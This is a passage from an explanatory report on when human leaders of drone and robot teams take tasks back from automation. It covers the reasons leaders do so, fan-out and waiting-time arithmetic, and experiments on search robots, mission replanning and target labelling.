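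People may take tasks back because they expect machines to be perfect. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (2025) contrasts this with how they excuse other people, whose mistakes they blame on circumstances. For example, they assume that a searcher who walks past a clue was tired, but that a drone that misses one has bad software.

Some of people's reluctance to rely on automation may exist before the machine makes a mistake. *Blame the Machine?* cites an experiment in which 130 business students judged predictions of stock prices. They discounted the same prediction more heavily when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person.

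The 2025 paper on financial advice also reviews experiments with the opposite result, called "algorithm appreciation", in which people consistently preferred an algorithm's judgement to a human's on various analytical tasks. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) notes that people often keep relying on flawed automation to save their attention for other tasks, even though aids that are right less than roughly 70 to 75 percent of the time can be worse than no aid. A busy team leader has the same incentive, so she might be more prone to rely too much on automation than the forecasters, who had no other tasks.

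Giving people feedback on their performance does not reliably fix either problem. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, feedback after each decision increased trust in the better aid and led students to rely on it more, but it did not stop others from following the worse one. Participants in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) also got immediate feedback, but their trust fell in both groups and did not track changes in the automation's reliability. Perhaps feedback makes errors harder to overlook, which helps only if successes are equally noticeable.

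### Not understanding what the machine is doing

The best evidence for the third step of the five-step argument comes from working railways. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed 21 experienced British signallers working alongside Automated Route Setting, which sets train routes from the timetable and decides which late train goes first. The system does not show which route it will set next. Signallers can switch it off, but they usually step in briefly to force or prevent a particular decision. An observer recorded each signaller's activity every five seconds for 90 minutes, and the signallers then filled in a questionnaire.

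Operators spent an average of 9 percent of their time intervening, but individuals ranged from 1 to 19 percent. The differences persisted between people who worked the same workstation at the same time of day. Those who intervened most were less likely to agree that they understood how the system worked or why it made its decisions. They also trusted it less and found it less predictable. Laboratory studies usually find that a machine's competence matters most for trust, but in this study understanding stood out. Balfe and colleagues suggest that automation in safety-critical work has to be reliable anyway, so other factors can affect trust.

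The comparison covers eight signallers who intervened little and five who intervened a lot, and it does not show whether poor understanding came before frequent intervention or after it. Poor understanding may lead signallers to intervene, or signallers who like to set routes themselves may not bother to learn the system's logic. Unlike in Lee's experiment, signallers who monitored the system more did not report trusting it less.

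Balfe and colleagues did not measure whether the trains would have run better without the interventions, so they had too little evidence to class them as disuse. In the European Union Agency for Railways' *New form of teamwork*, Michèle Rieth explains that another automatic route-setting system usually has no access to current delays and lets trains through on a first-come, first-served basis. When trains run late, that order can be wrong, and the signaller has to step in. Understanding such a system well will therefore sometimes lead a signaller to intervene more.

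### Answering for the result

A leader may take a task back, even when she judges the machine's ability correctly, because she will have to explain what went wrong. She might think a drone's program slightly better than she is at searching a ravine and still prefer to fly the drone herself, because if the search missed a hiker, she could account for her own flying but not for the program's.

Accountability also affects the design of whole systems. Rieth suggests that air traffic control leaves humans to carry out most decisions partly because controllers remain responsible, and partly because aircraft, unlike trains, cannot safely stop if something goes wrong.

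Responsibility also makes delegation slower, since a person who answers for a machine's work has to check it. Let m be the time she needs to do the task by hand, c the time she needs to check the machine's version, and p the share of versions she then has to redo by hand. Delegating takes c + pm on average. If a task takes four minutes by hand and three to check, and she has to redo one version in three, delegating takes 3 + 4/3, or about four minutes and twenty seconds, which is longer than doing the task herself. A leader who takes the task back for this reason is not being unreasonably distrustful. Delegating could save her time if checking got quicker or she no longer had to check every case.

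Unclear responsibility may also be harmful. Nobody had told the students in Wiczorek and Meyer's study which decisions belonged to the machine, and the researchers suspect that the students fell back on an idea of teamwork and divided the work badly. The researchers did not test this, but it would explain why the students, like people who give every colleague some say, followed a poor aid and neglected a good one.

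Accountability does not necessarily lead people to take tasks back, either. If an organisation's procedures require the coordinator to follow the planning program, she risks more blame for departing from it than for letting it fail.

### Keeping a skill and keeping the interesting work

Lee and Seppelt report that some pilots switch off the autopilot and fly by hand to stay in practice, because flying skills can fade when the autopilot does the flying. These pilots may trust the autopilot and still want to be ready to take over if it fails.

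People also take tasks back, or want to, because they like them. Rieth's example is the Arrival Manager, which proposes the best order for aircraft approaching an airport. Controllers used to work out this order themselves, and some saw it as the creative part of the job. With the system, they have to spend time checking its sequence and then carry it out more or less passively, and some felt disenfranchised. The people who introduced the Arrival Manager had not considered that it automated the task that attracted controllers to the work.

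Rieth does not report how many controllers felt this way, or that any of them went back to sequencing by hand, so the case is evidence of a motive but doesn't show that controllers took tasks back. The motive is plausible, given the earlier laboratory finding that people feel they contribute too little beside very capable automation. Rieth warns that job dissatisfaction, lower motivation and eventually poorer performance may follow.

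As a remedy, she proposes letting controllers divide the work flexibly. They would use the Arrival Manager in stressful traffic and do the sequencing themselves in calm periods, partly for practice. This fits the five-step argument, which is weakest in quiet periods. But people may not choose this pattern on their own. Lee and Seppelt warn that operators with poorly matched trust are more willing to delegate when they have little to do than when they are busy. In Patton's warehouse experiment, making the work harder had no significant effect on whether students chose the alert, apparently because they did not notice that they were doing worse. In the ship task, use of the aid rose only from 52 percent with five ships to 63 percent with twenty.

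### Which reasons justify taking over?

All of these causes can explain why a leader takes over a task, but the takeover is justified only if it helps the team more than her absence as leader hurts it. This is often the case when the machine lacks information she has, like the route-setting system that has no data on delays, or when it is working in conditions where she knows it fails.

Trust and self-confidence are a person's estimates of how well the machine and they themselves can do a task, and they justify taking the task back only as far as they are accurate. Patton's results suggest that people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they need help. A leader would do better to compare her own record with the machine's on the same kind of case, if those records exist.

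A single visible mistake is weak evidence that automation is unreliable. A drone that judges 95 percent of photographs correctly will get about one in twenty wrong, so a coordinator learns little from seeing one error. But if the mistake reveals a pattern, such as failure on sun-warmed rock, the coordinator is justified in taking over those photographs and leaving the rest to the drone.

Not understanding a machine can be enough reason to take a task back from it when mistakes have serious consequences, as in the Marvin game. But when a drone is circling some trees, a person usually has time to ask it where it is going next.

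Being answerable for the result gives a leader a reason to want the best one, which sometimes means leaving the machine alone. It justifies doing the work by hand if the rules require her own judgement, or if checking the machine's work takes as long as doing it herself. Wanting to avoid blame explains why a leader might take over, but it doesn't justify doing so.

Keeping a skill is a good reason to take a task back at a time chosen for practice, but not during an emergency. Much the same is true of enjoying the work. A controller who misses sequencing aircraft can make a strong case to her managers for a different division of labour on quiet afternoons, but missing it is a weak reason to ignore the Arrival Manager while a dozen aircraft are waiting to land.

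## What happens to the rest of the team when the leader takes over one task?

A leader can use a few lines of arithmetic, with only two durations for each team member, to estimate how much a takeover will set back the rest of her team.

### How many drones can one person direct?

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich use a very simple robot to explain two measures. The user gives the robot a compass direction, and it travels that way until it meets a tree or a rock, where it stops and waits. Neglect time (NT) is how long the robot works acceptably without the user's attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the user then needs to get it working acceptably again. The user usually spends most of the interaction time thinking rather than pressing buttons, which makes it hard to measure.

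The share of the user's time that one robot takes up is its attention demand:

attention demand = IT ÷ (NT + IT)

Suppose each of the coordinator's drones searches for 8 minutes by itself and then needs 2 minutes of her time. Its attention demand is 2 ÷ 10, or one fifth, so five drones would keep her fully occupied. Fan-out is the inverse of the attention demand:

fan-out = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT ÷ IT + 1

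Here the formula gives 8 ÷ 2 + 1 = 5. Four drones can work while she attends to a fifth, which is the added 1.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use the same idea to work out what people can do with the time that autonomous robots free up, including managing more robots. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, also use the equation in reverse, to calculate how much effort the interaction takes from a direct measurement of fan-out.

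A robot under continuous manual control has a neglect time close to zero, which makes the fan-out about 1. When the coordinator takes over a drone, she can direct only that drone, instead of five, while she flies it.

Distrust has a similar but milder effect, because users who do not trust a robot intervene much sooner, as Olsen and Goodrich note. If the coordinator attends to each drone after 4 minutes instead of 8, her fan-out falls from 5 to 3, even though the drones are as capable as before. Early intervention is sometimes sensible, since users in their experiments often saw that a robot was wandering into a dead end before the robot detected a problem.

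A high fan-out doesn't necessarily mean that a team gets more done. A slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its neglect time rises even though it covers less ground per minute.

### A ten-minute takeover

Suppose the coordinator borrows a fifth drone, which brings her team up to its fan-out. She spends 2 minutes on each drone in turn, and when she finishes with the fifth, the first needs her again. This time, she flies the first drone by hand for 10 minutes instead of spending the usual 2 on it.

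The second drone needs her at minute 2 and gets her attention at minute 10, so it waits 8 minutes. The third needs her at minute 4 and gets her attention at minute 12, which is also a wait of 8 minutes. The fourth and fifth wait just as long. The team loses 4 × 8 = 32 drone-minutes, and the rotation then continues as before, 8 minutes late. In general, if a fully occupied leader of n drones spends h minutes on a takeover, the others lose

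(n − 1) × (h − IT) drone-minutes

Taking over is worthwhile only if it saves more drone time than it loses. If the coordinator searches a ravine by hand in 10 minutes and the drone would have needed 20, she saves 10 drone-minutes but loses 32. If the drone was about to hit a cliff with an hour of the search left, she saves up to 60 drone-minutes, so she is right to take over. But if she could have saved the drone in 2 minutes by ordering it to climb, the other 8 minutes of flying gained her very little.

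But if three drones need her at even intervals, one every 3 minutes and 20 seconds, she can take over the first for 3 minutes without making the others wait, because she finishes 20 seconds before the second needs her. The three drones normally take up 6 of every 10 minutes of her time. The table shows the total waiting time, in drone-minutes, for teams of different sizes whose drones need her at even intervals.

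| Drones | Share of the leader's time they normally take | Lost in a 3-minute takeover | Lost in a 10-minute takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 60% | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.5 | 21 |
| 5 | 100% | 4 | 32 |

A short takeover causes almost no delay for the other machines until the team is close to its fan-out. A long one delays them in every team and also changes when they next need the leader. After a 10-minute takeover in the team of three, the drones need the leader one right after another, so a 3-minute takeover of the first would now keep each of the others waiting for a minute.

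### How far to trust the arithmetic

These figures assume that all the drones are equal, that neglect and interaction times never vary, and that a drone does nothing useful while it waits.

Members that need different amounts of attention are easy to account for, because their demands add up. A ground crew that needs a 3-minute radio call every 15 minutes takes a fifth of the coordinator's time, as much as a drone does, so she cannot keep up with both the crew and five drones. The effect of waiting is harder to quantify, because a minute lost above the hiker's last known position matters much more than a minute lost above ground the crew has already searched.

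When the times vary, two drones will sometimes need the coordinator at once, even if she has time to spare on average. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people who were busy more than 70 percent of the time performed significantly worse. By that standard, the coordinator could manage three drones but not four.

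A drone may also do something useful or harmful while it waits for the leader. Cummings and Mitchell point out that designers can usually program a vehicle to follow a fallback plan if nobody attends to it. A drone that keeps searching, but slightly less well, loses only part of each minute it waits. A drone that keeps flying in the wrong direction uses up its battery and then has to fly back.

### Adding the time that drones spend waiting

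The basic formula also assumes that the leader attends to each drone the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell drop this assumption. People can solve only one complex problem at a time, so problems that arrive together form a queue. A drone may also wait because the leader has not noticed that it needs her, which they attribute to a loss of situation awareness. They add both kinds of waiting time (WT) to the interaction time:

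fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

If each of the coordinator's drones waits an average of 2 minutes before she gets to it, her fan-out falls from 5 to 3 (8 ÷ (2 + 2) + 1 = 3).

These waits were measured in a simulation in which 12 people each supervised four drones on a mission to attack targets at set times. Nine of the 12 had some flying experience, though none had operated real drones. The simulated drones flew themselves along planned routes, and participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Some participants had only a table of times to help them, and others had a visual timeline. In the most automated version, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

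Drones lost far more time because participants overlooked them than because participants were busy with another drone. Waits caused by lost situation awareness averaged 264 seconds, while waits in a queue averaged 35. Adding these waits to the formula cut the predicted number of drones per person by 36 to 67 percent in the busier sessions. The most automated version had the smallest cut, 36 percent, so even people with relatively little to do failed to notice some problems.

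The participants who struggled most had software that highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to relieve them. They became fixated on improving the timetable and lost track of the drones. A leader can therefore neglect her team by becoming absorbed in one problem, even if she doesn't take over any tasks. But only three people used each version of the software, so the differences between versions are weak evidence.

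### Costs that the count of waiting minutes leaves out

The 32 drone-minutes in the example are probably an underestimate, because the coordinator will not be ready to help the second drone as soon as she stops flying the first. She has to remember where it was going and work out what has changed, which Cummings and Mitchell call cognitive reorientation. They could not measure this separately, because cursor movements showed which drone a participant was dealing with but not when the participant had fully shifted their attention to it.

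Suppose the coordinator needs one extra minute to reorient herself to each of the four drones she has neglected. This delays all five drones in the rotation by another 4 minutes, which adds 20 drone-minutes and brings the total loss to 52. Reorientation would matter much less if the team had spare time to absorb the delay.

While she is flying, she also sees the mountain through only one camera. *Swarm Metaverse for Multi-Level Autonomy Using Digital Twins* (Nguyen, Hussein and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier research on people who work with groups of robots and reports that people perform better when they supervise than when they control low-level actions. It attributes the operators' poorer performance to exhaustion, the distraction of switching between tasks and reduced situation awareness.

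The coordinator's flying may also conflict with the other members' plans. If she takes the drone out of its assigned area, a second drone may have to turn aside to avoid it, and the planning program may send a third to fill a gap that she is about to fill herself. The ground crew may set off up one side of the ravine expecting photographs of it that will never arrive. None of these members is waiting for her, so the formula does not include this loss. She can prevent much of it by telling the crew and the planning program what she is about to do, although this also takes time.

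The leader cannot assume that flying by hand will make up for these drawbacks by being faster in an emergency. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), Cummings described a small drone experiment in which supervisory control helped in normal conditions. In a simulated accident, supervisory control could slow people down, but no more than manual control did.

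### When a command comes too early

A leader can do harm by turning her attention to a robot swarm too soon. A swarm is a group of robots, usually simple ones, that each adjust their movements to those of their neighbours. Suppose the leader tells a swarm to form a line and then, halfway through, tells it to form a circle. The robots begin the circle from scattered positions, and each reacts to neighbours that have not yet settled. They may take longer to form the circle than if she had let them finish the line.

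The term for this is neglect benevolence, which *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* introduced in a study of people directing a swarm despite communication delays. If the leader waits t minutes before giving a command, and the swarm then takes s(t) minutes to settle into the new arrangement, the total time is

T(t) = t + s(t)

Waiting to command the swarm saves time as long as each extra minute of waiting shortens the settling by more than a minute. For example, if the swarm would need 9 minutes to settle after an immediate command but only 4 after a 3-minute wait, waiting reduces the total from 9 minutes to 7.

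*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proves that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear dynamical systems, in which the rate of change is a weighted sum of the current state and any outside input. It also presents an algorithm for calculating the best moment to give a command, because people have only a limited ability to judge it. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) finds that people can learn to give commands close to the best moment. A display that shows how far the robots have converged can help them.

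A swarm may therefore do better without its leader while she is busy with a takeover. But if she takes over one of the swarm's own robots before the swarm has settled, the neighbouring robots will react to it, and she may disturb the whole group. The proof covers only certain mathematical models of swarms, and the coordinator's five drones are not a swarm in this sense. They search separate areas without steering by each other, so any time they spend waiting for her is lost.

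### Predicted and measured team sizes

Olsen and Goodrich propose two ways to measure fan-out. A researcher can add robots until the team's performance stops improving, or give one person more robots than they can use and count how many are working acceptably at any moment. Olsen and Goodrich expect the measured number to be lower than the formula predicts. There may be too little work for every robot, since two targets need only two robots, and robots in a crowded space get in each other's way. People can also keep track of only a limited number of robots at once, and each interaction takes more effort as the team grows.

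Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which one person controlled between 1 and 12 aircraft, or between 1 and 8 ground vehicles. The range is wide partly because some vehicles could do more by themselves than others. In simulated search and rescue missions that Nguyen and colleagues describe, teams did better when the number of robots rose from four to eight, but worse when it rose to twelve. The experimenters attributed the drop to the person's growing workload and the declining performance of each robot.

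Neither these measurements nor the formula provides a standard team size. Cummings and Mitchell present even their corrected version of the formula as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person could control, rather than a forecast. The formula is most useful for comparing two designs for the same job, or for showing a leader that her team is already too big. Some of Cummings and Mitchell's participants could not effectively control their four drones.

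### How many uncrewed aircraft do pilots lead now?

The United States Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fight alongside crewed ones, and plans to have 500 ready for combat by 2032. The F-22 is due to be the first fighter to work with them, and in the Air Force's recent flight tests with it, one pilot has led one drone. FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight* describes an October 2025 test in which the pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20, an older drone that often stands in for the new ones. The Air Force Times' *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (2026) describes another test, in which an F-22 pilot sent an MQ-20 to waypoints, put it on patrol and had it engage simulated targets.

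In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed one of the new aircraft, a YFQ-44A, for the first time. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, quotes the Air Force's statement that the pilot gave "high-level tactical directives to a single YFQ-44A". The aircraft's own software interpreted and carried out these directives, according to Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*. The pilot therefore delegated the flying, which keeps interaction time short.

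Fletcher (2026), in *Navy F-35 pilots train to wield drones with touchscreen tablets*, reports that Navy pilots have led larger groups in simulators, directing several combat drones at once. She adds that Air Force pilots practised combat manoeuvres with two real XQ-58A drones in 2025. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, describes several of the new aircraft flying in formation using autonomy software. The flight is evidence that the aircraft can coordinate with each other, which should reduce a leader's work, but it does not show that one pilot can lead them all in combat.

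The number of drones per pilot is still undecided, at least in public. Past proposals have ranged from three to eight, according to *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026). Trevithick also quotes Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, who warned in December 2026 that "we risk drowning people in the data".

The fan-out formula shows why commanding eight drones would be demanding for a fighter pilot, who also has to fly and fight in her own aircraft. If that takes half her attention, each drone can have at most one sixteenth, or 5 seconds in every 80. That might be enough for a drone that needs only an occasional short order, but she would have no time left to take one over.

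Civilian operators have permission to run much larger teams, under tight restrictions. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for the delivery company Wing allowed one remote pilot to operate up to 50 small drones between May and August 2025. The drones had to follow preplanned routes inside an electronic boundary, over areas closed to outsiders. The agency's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Zipline, another delivery company, allows up to 10 drones per pilot until July 2027. It requires observers to share the work by watching the surrounding airspace, and it forbids carrying other people's goods for payment. Both certificates set legal maximums and do not show that any pilot has led that many drones well.

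A permanent American rule for drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight could make such teams more common. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* describes a "flight coordinator" in the proposed rule who could monitor several drones at once. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version was still under federal review in early December 2026.

Wing's waiver allows manual flights "as necessary", which could cause long delays in a team of 50 drones. Suppose the pilot is fully occupied and gives each drone 10 seconds of attention in every 500. If she flies one by hand for 10 minutes, each of the other 49 waits nearly 10 minutes, and the team loses about 480 drone-minutes. The waiver requires automatic emergency actions, such as returning home or holding position, and a separate system on each drone to bring it down safely if its controls fail.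 These measures could keep the waiting drones from causing an accident, but the drones' work would still be late.

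## What have experiments and field data shown about human intervention?

Calculations of waiting time show how a takeover could set a team back, but not whether real teams lose more from interventions than they gain. Answering that requires comparing teams whose leader steps in with teams whose leader holds back, which researchers have seldom done with real robots.

### Search missions with and without an operator

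Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) made one of the few such comparisons in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*. They modelled their missions on the Subterranean Challenge, a contest organised by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which teams of robots searched unfamiliar tunnels and caves for objects such as ropes, drills and mannequins representing survivors.

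The main experiment consisted of twelve half-hour missions at a test site in Brisbane, each with three or four ground robots and 16 hidden objects. On each of three courses, two expert operators each did one run directing the robots as he saw fit, then a second run in which he launched the robots and let them explore on their own. In both runs, the operator checked the robots' photographs and submitted the finds for scoring, because the image software raised too many false alarms to work unchecked.

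| Missions | Found with the operator directing | Found by the robots exploring alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 and 10 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 16 | 16 |
| All | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the second total as 81, which apparently includes two objects the operator submitted after time ran out in mission 8.

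The directed teams did better in three pairs of missions and equally well in the other three. Seven of their eleven extra finds came from missions 5 and 6, where an added obstacle left only a narrow gap and the robots exploring alone failed to search much of the area beyond it. The operator said afterwards that he could have solved the problem by driving a robot a little way past a chair, or probably just by setting a couple of waypoints. Much of the measured benefit of having an operator may therefore have come from a small amount of help in one place.

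The operators also steered robots by hand for an average of only about two minutes per mission. For 70 percent of the time, the robots moved by themselves but followed tasks or priorities the operator had set. The experiment is therefore good evidence for having a human leader, but much weaker evidence about the leader taking manual control.

Directing the robots seems to have slowed the operators' other work. Operators took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new find when they were directing the robots, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they had to leave the robots alone. They then took another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 31 seconds.

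In mission 1, a robot photographed the mannequin survivor after 43 seconds, but the operator didn't look at the photograph until almost 11 minutes into the mission and reported the survivor at 13 minutes 50 seconds. In mission 2, the robots took three and a half minutes longer to find the same mannequin, but the operator reported it about six minutes sooner. In a real rescue, reporting a survivor six minutes sooner could matter more than finding several extra ropes and helmets.

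This is the most direct evidence so far for the fourth step of the argument, that other work waits while the leader attends to one member. But the directed mission always came first, so by the second mission the operators had already seen the same objects in the same places. Nobody had asked them to report finds as fast as possible. Only two operators took part, and each had done about 100 earlier runs, so the results may not apply to a coordinator who leads a robot team twice a year.

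### Changing a planner's plan

Operators can intervene too much even when they never control the vehicles manually. In a simulated military mission, 31 people each supervised four uncrewed vehicles that looked for moving targets, tracked them and attacked hostile ones once the operator approved. An automated planner divided up the work. A button lit up every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the session, to offer a new plan, which the operator could accept, change or reject. Operators could also ask for a new plan at any time.

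Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, report that rapid replanning could cause high workload and poorer system performance. Operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own made more work for themselves and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

In *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Clare (2010) reports that about 35 percent of participants were frustrated by the planner. Some wrote that they did not understand what it was doing or that its priorities differed from theirs. This fits the third step of the argument, in which a puzzled leader intervenes. But participants who performed poorly also tended to have a negative attitude to uncrewed aircraft in general, and those with video game experience tended to cooperate more with the planner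 and perform better. The operators who imposed their own replans may therefore have differed from the rest in skill as well as behaviour.

In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues analyzed the same experiment further and found a large benefit from human input. They looked only at the nine participants who dealt with new plans when the software prompted them. These nine still changed about 30 percent of the plans. They were compared with one operator who opened every new plan on cue, accepted it at once and never added a search task.

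The nine found more targets at every prompting rate, by more than 20 percent and up to 50 percent. They also covered up to 30 percent more ground when the prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds, but not when they came every 120 seconds. They made no measurable difference to how well the vehicles tracked targets already found, or to the number of hostile targets destroyed.

The planner's design helps explain this pattern. Working out a search path takes much more computation as the path gets longer, so the software planned only four waypoints ahead. A person could see a neglected corner of the map and send a vehicle there. Tracking required fast, precise calculations about where targets and vehicles would be next, so a person had little to add.

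Frequent replanning may also hurt by taking vehicles away from searching. They searched only when they had no more urgent task, and each approved plan could release new tracking or attack tasks. With the obedient operator, the area searched grew steadily as the interval between plans lengthened. An operator who keeps asking for better plans can therefore reduce the time vehicles spend searching.

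The 50 percent figure shows what a good operator can add, and an average one might add much less. Cummings and colleagues did not compare the other 22 participants, who had performed significantly worse, with the obedient operator. An employer who cannot choose only the best third of the staff would need that comparison. The nine were also busy only 44 percent of the time on average, well below the level at which performance usually starts to suffer, so they had time to think about the plans.

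Later experiments let operators choose how often the software prompted them, and most did. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Real-time Replanning of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) reports that the prompting rate at the start of a session significantly affected the rates operators chose later. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* describes operators who favoured particular intervals whatever interval they started with. In that study, more replanning led the vehicles to destroy more targets but track them less well, so whether it is an improvement depends on the mission. The operators' choices in both studies also suggest that leaders sometimes intervene at a certain rate out of habit or because of a default setting, rather than because the machines need them that often.

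### Correcting a machine's judgement

Overriding a machine takes less time than doing its job, and should still give the leader some of the benefit of human judgement. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) tested several ways of dividing that judgement between a person and four simulated drones. The drones flew along possible convoy routes and photographed soldiers, and the participant or the drones then labelled each soldier as friendly, neutral or enemy. Finally, the participant chose a route free of enemies.

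Each of the 41 people in the analysis completed four five-minute missions, one under each arrangement. The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire, where a higher score means a heavier workload.

| How the labelling worked | Targets correct | Workload | Wrong routes, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant labelled every target without help | 84.3% | 61.2 | 4 |
| The drone suggested a label and the participant chose one | 85.0% | 60.8 | 0 |
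| The drone chose a label and the participant confirmed or changed it | 89.1% | 54.0 | 1 |
| The drone labelled the target and the participant could change it later | 88.5% | 52.6 | 2 |

People did significantly better, with less work and less stress, under the last two arrangements than under the first two. Labelling everything by hand, as a leader does when she takes that stage of the task back, gave the lowest score at the highest workload.

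Drones that only suggested a label helped surprisingly little. Participants still had to examine each photograph and pick a label, and some began to doubt themselves when the drone was wrong. They also took the most photographs by hand in this condition, which Rebensky and colleagues interpret as a sign of distrust. Letting the drone fill in the label saved effort, although the drones were equally accurate in both conditions.

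The last two arrangements did not differ significantly in accuracy, but people corrected fewer of the drones' labelling errors and found fewer of the targets the drones had missed when they no longer had to confirm each label. Rebensky and colleagues suspect complacency and recommend that a person confirm each label before it takes effect. The route choices offer little support for their view, because differences of two or three people out of 41 could easily be chance.

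No group of drones worked without a participant, so the experiment did not directly measure how much the human corrections helped. As a rough estimate, the drones alone would have labelled 22 of the 26 targets correctly (85 percent), because they missed 2 and mislabelled 2. If the scores in the table count the same 26 targets, people who checked the drones' labels got about 23 right, roughly one more per mission than the drones alone, and people who did all the labelling themselves added none.

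Rebensky and colleagues removed six participants whose trust ratings or numbers of manually taken photographs were far from the average. This is a common way to handle outliers, but it may have excluded the people who intervened most. The missions were also short, and the participants knew that the drones made mistakes about one time in ten, whereas leaders in the field often don't know the error rate.

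### Changing what the machine aims for

A leader who disagrees with a series of plans may do better to change the planner's priorities than to correct each plan. Clare tested this with 30 people in a similar simulation. The priorities were fixed in one version of the software, while in the others the operator could tell the planner to pursue a single aim or a combination of several.

Neither version with adjustable priorities significantly changed overall performance or workload. Operators who had to choose a single aim did better at individual goals such as finding new targets, but some of them also broke mission rules, for example by destroying a target without permission. Operators rated their own performance and confidence highest when they could combine several aims, although the result was not measurably better, so a leader's sense that her intervention helped is poor evidence that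 it did.

Clare also reviews earlier planning experiments, whose results were mixed. In one on vehicle routing, people who guided an algorithm sometimes got better results than it would have produced alone, but their success varied. In another, people assigned missiles to targets, either with a search program whose priorities they could adjust or by a more manual method. Both methods led to equally good plans, though the manual one took more steps. The planner did not have to act within seconds, and no other machines were waiting, so this result is what the argument would predict for a person with time to spare.

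### Why are records of interventions hard to read?

People tend to intervene when things are already going badly. If an organisation compares its records of jobs in which the leader stepped in with those in which she did not, useful interventions can therefore look harmful.

Suppose a rescue service has records of 100 drone flights. In 80 of them the drone has no trouble and completes its search 90 percent of the time. In the other 20 it gets into difficulty and, left alone, would complete its search only 30 percent of the time. The coordinator takes over all 20 and completes half of them, which raises the total number of completed searches from 78 to 82. Yet in her records the success rate is 50 percent with a takeover and 90 percent without one, so taking over appears to do harm, because she took over only the difficult flights.

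The same records can also hide real harm. Suppose the takeovers keep other drones waiting, which lowers the success rate of the 80 ordinary flights from 90 to 84 percent. The service now completes about 77 searches, fewer than if the coordinator had never taken over, even though each takeover did better than the drone would have done. The loss appears only in the flights she did not take over.

Comparing only difficult jobs does not easily correct for this, because the difficulty may be hard to separate from the leader's state of mind. One operator in the search missions said he had intervened more than usual on one course, but did not know whether the course was harder or he was in a bad mood after trouble with the robots.

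Robinson and colleagues analysed recordings of four earlier runs in natural caves and credited the operators' redirection of the robots with two extra finds. But all four runs ended with the same score of four, and there were no runs without an operator. Without redirection, the robots might have reached the same places later or found something else.

Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding in advance, preferably at random, which teams may intervene. Robinson and colleagues did decide in advance, but they always ran the conditions in the same order. Their robots-only missions also gave operators a rare chance to see what happened when they wanted to step in and couldn't. When a robot entered an area of grass in one mission, an operator would have steered it away, and it then fell. In another, an operator thought the robots had chosen routes that would leave too little time to cover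 the course, but they covered it quickly and he admitted he was wrong. These are only anecdotes, but several hundred such cases would let a researcher estimate how often a leader's urge to intervene is right.

Even in a well-designed comparison, a team whose leader may intervene also has a leader who sets priorities, notices gaps and checks results, so its advantage cannot be attributed to the interventions alone. The interventions in these experiments were also mostly mild. Participants in the replanning experiment assigned tasks to the vehicles but did not fly them. In Rebensky's study, the drones kept flying themselves while participants changed a label or took a photograph. None of these studies measured what happens to a team when its leader spends ten minutes doing one machine's job, which is the case that worries critics of leaders taking over.

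The result can also depend on how plans are scored. Clare describes a small experiment in which six people planned missions for several drones. The plans that scored best on target value and time taken came from software that did not let participants change the planning priorities. But participants said afterwards that they had also considered other things, such as their own tolerance for risk. A score that ignores losses will underrate someone who accepts a slower route to avoid losing a drone.

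### When did stepping in help?

Intervention helped most when the leader had information that the machine lacked and could pass it on quickly. The robots that stopped at the narrow gap did not detect that much of the course lay beyond it. The planner that looked four waypoints ahead could not take account of a distant part of the map. In both cases, a person could correct the problem by pointing to a place and letting the machines plan the route.

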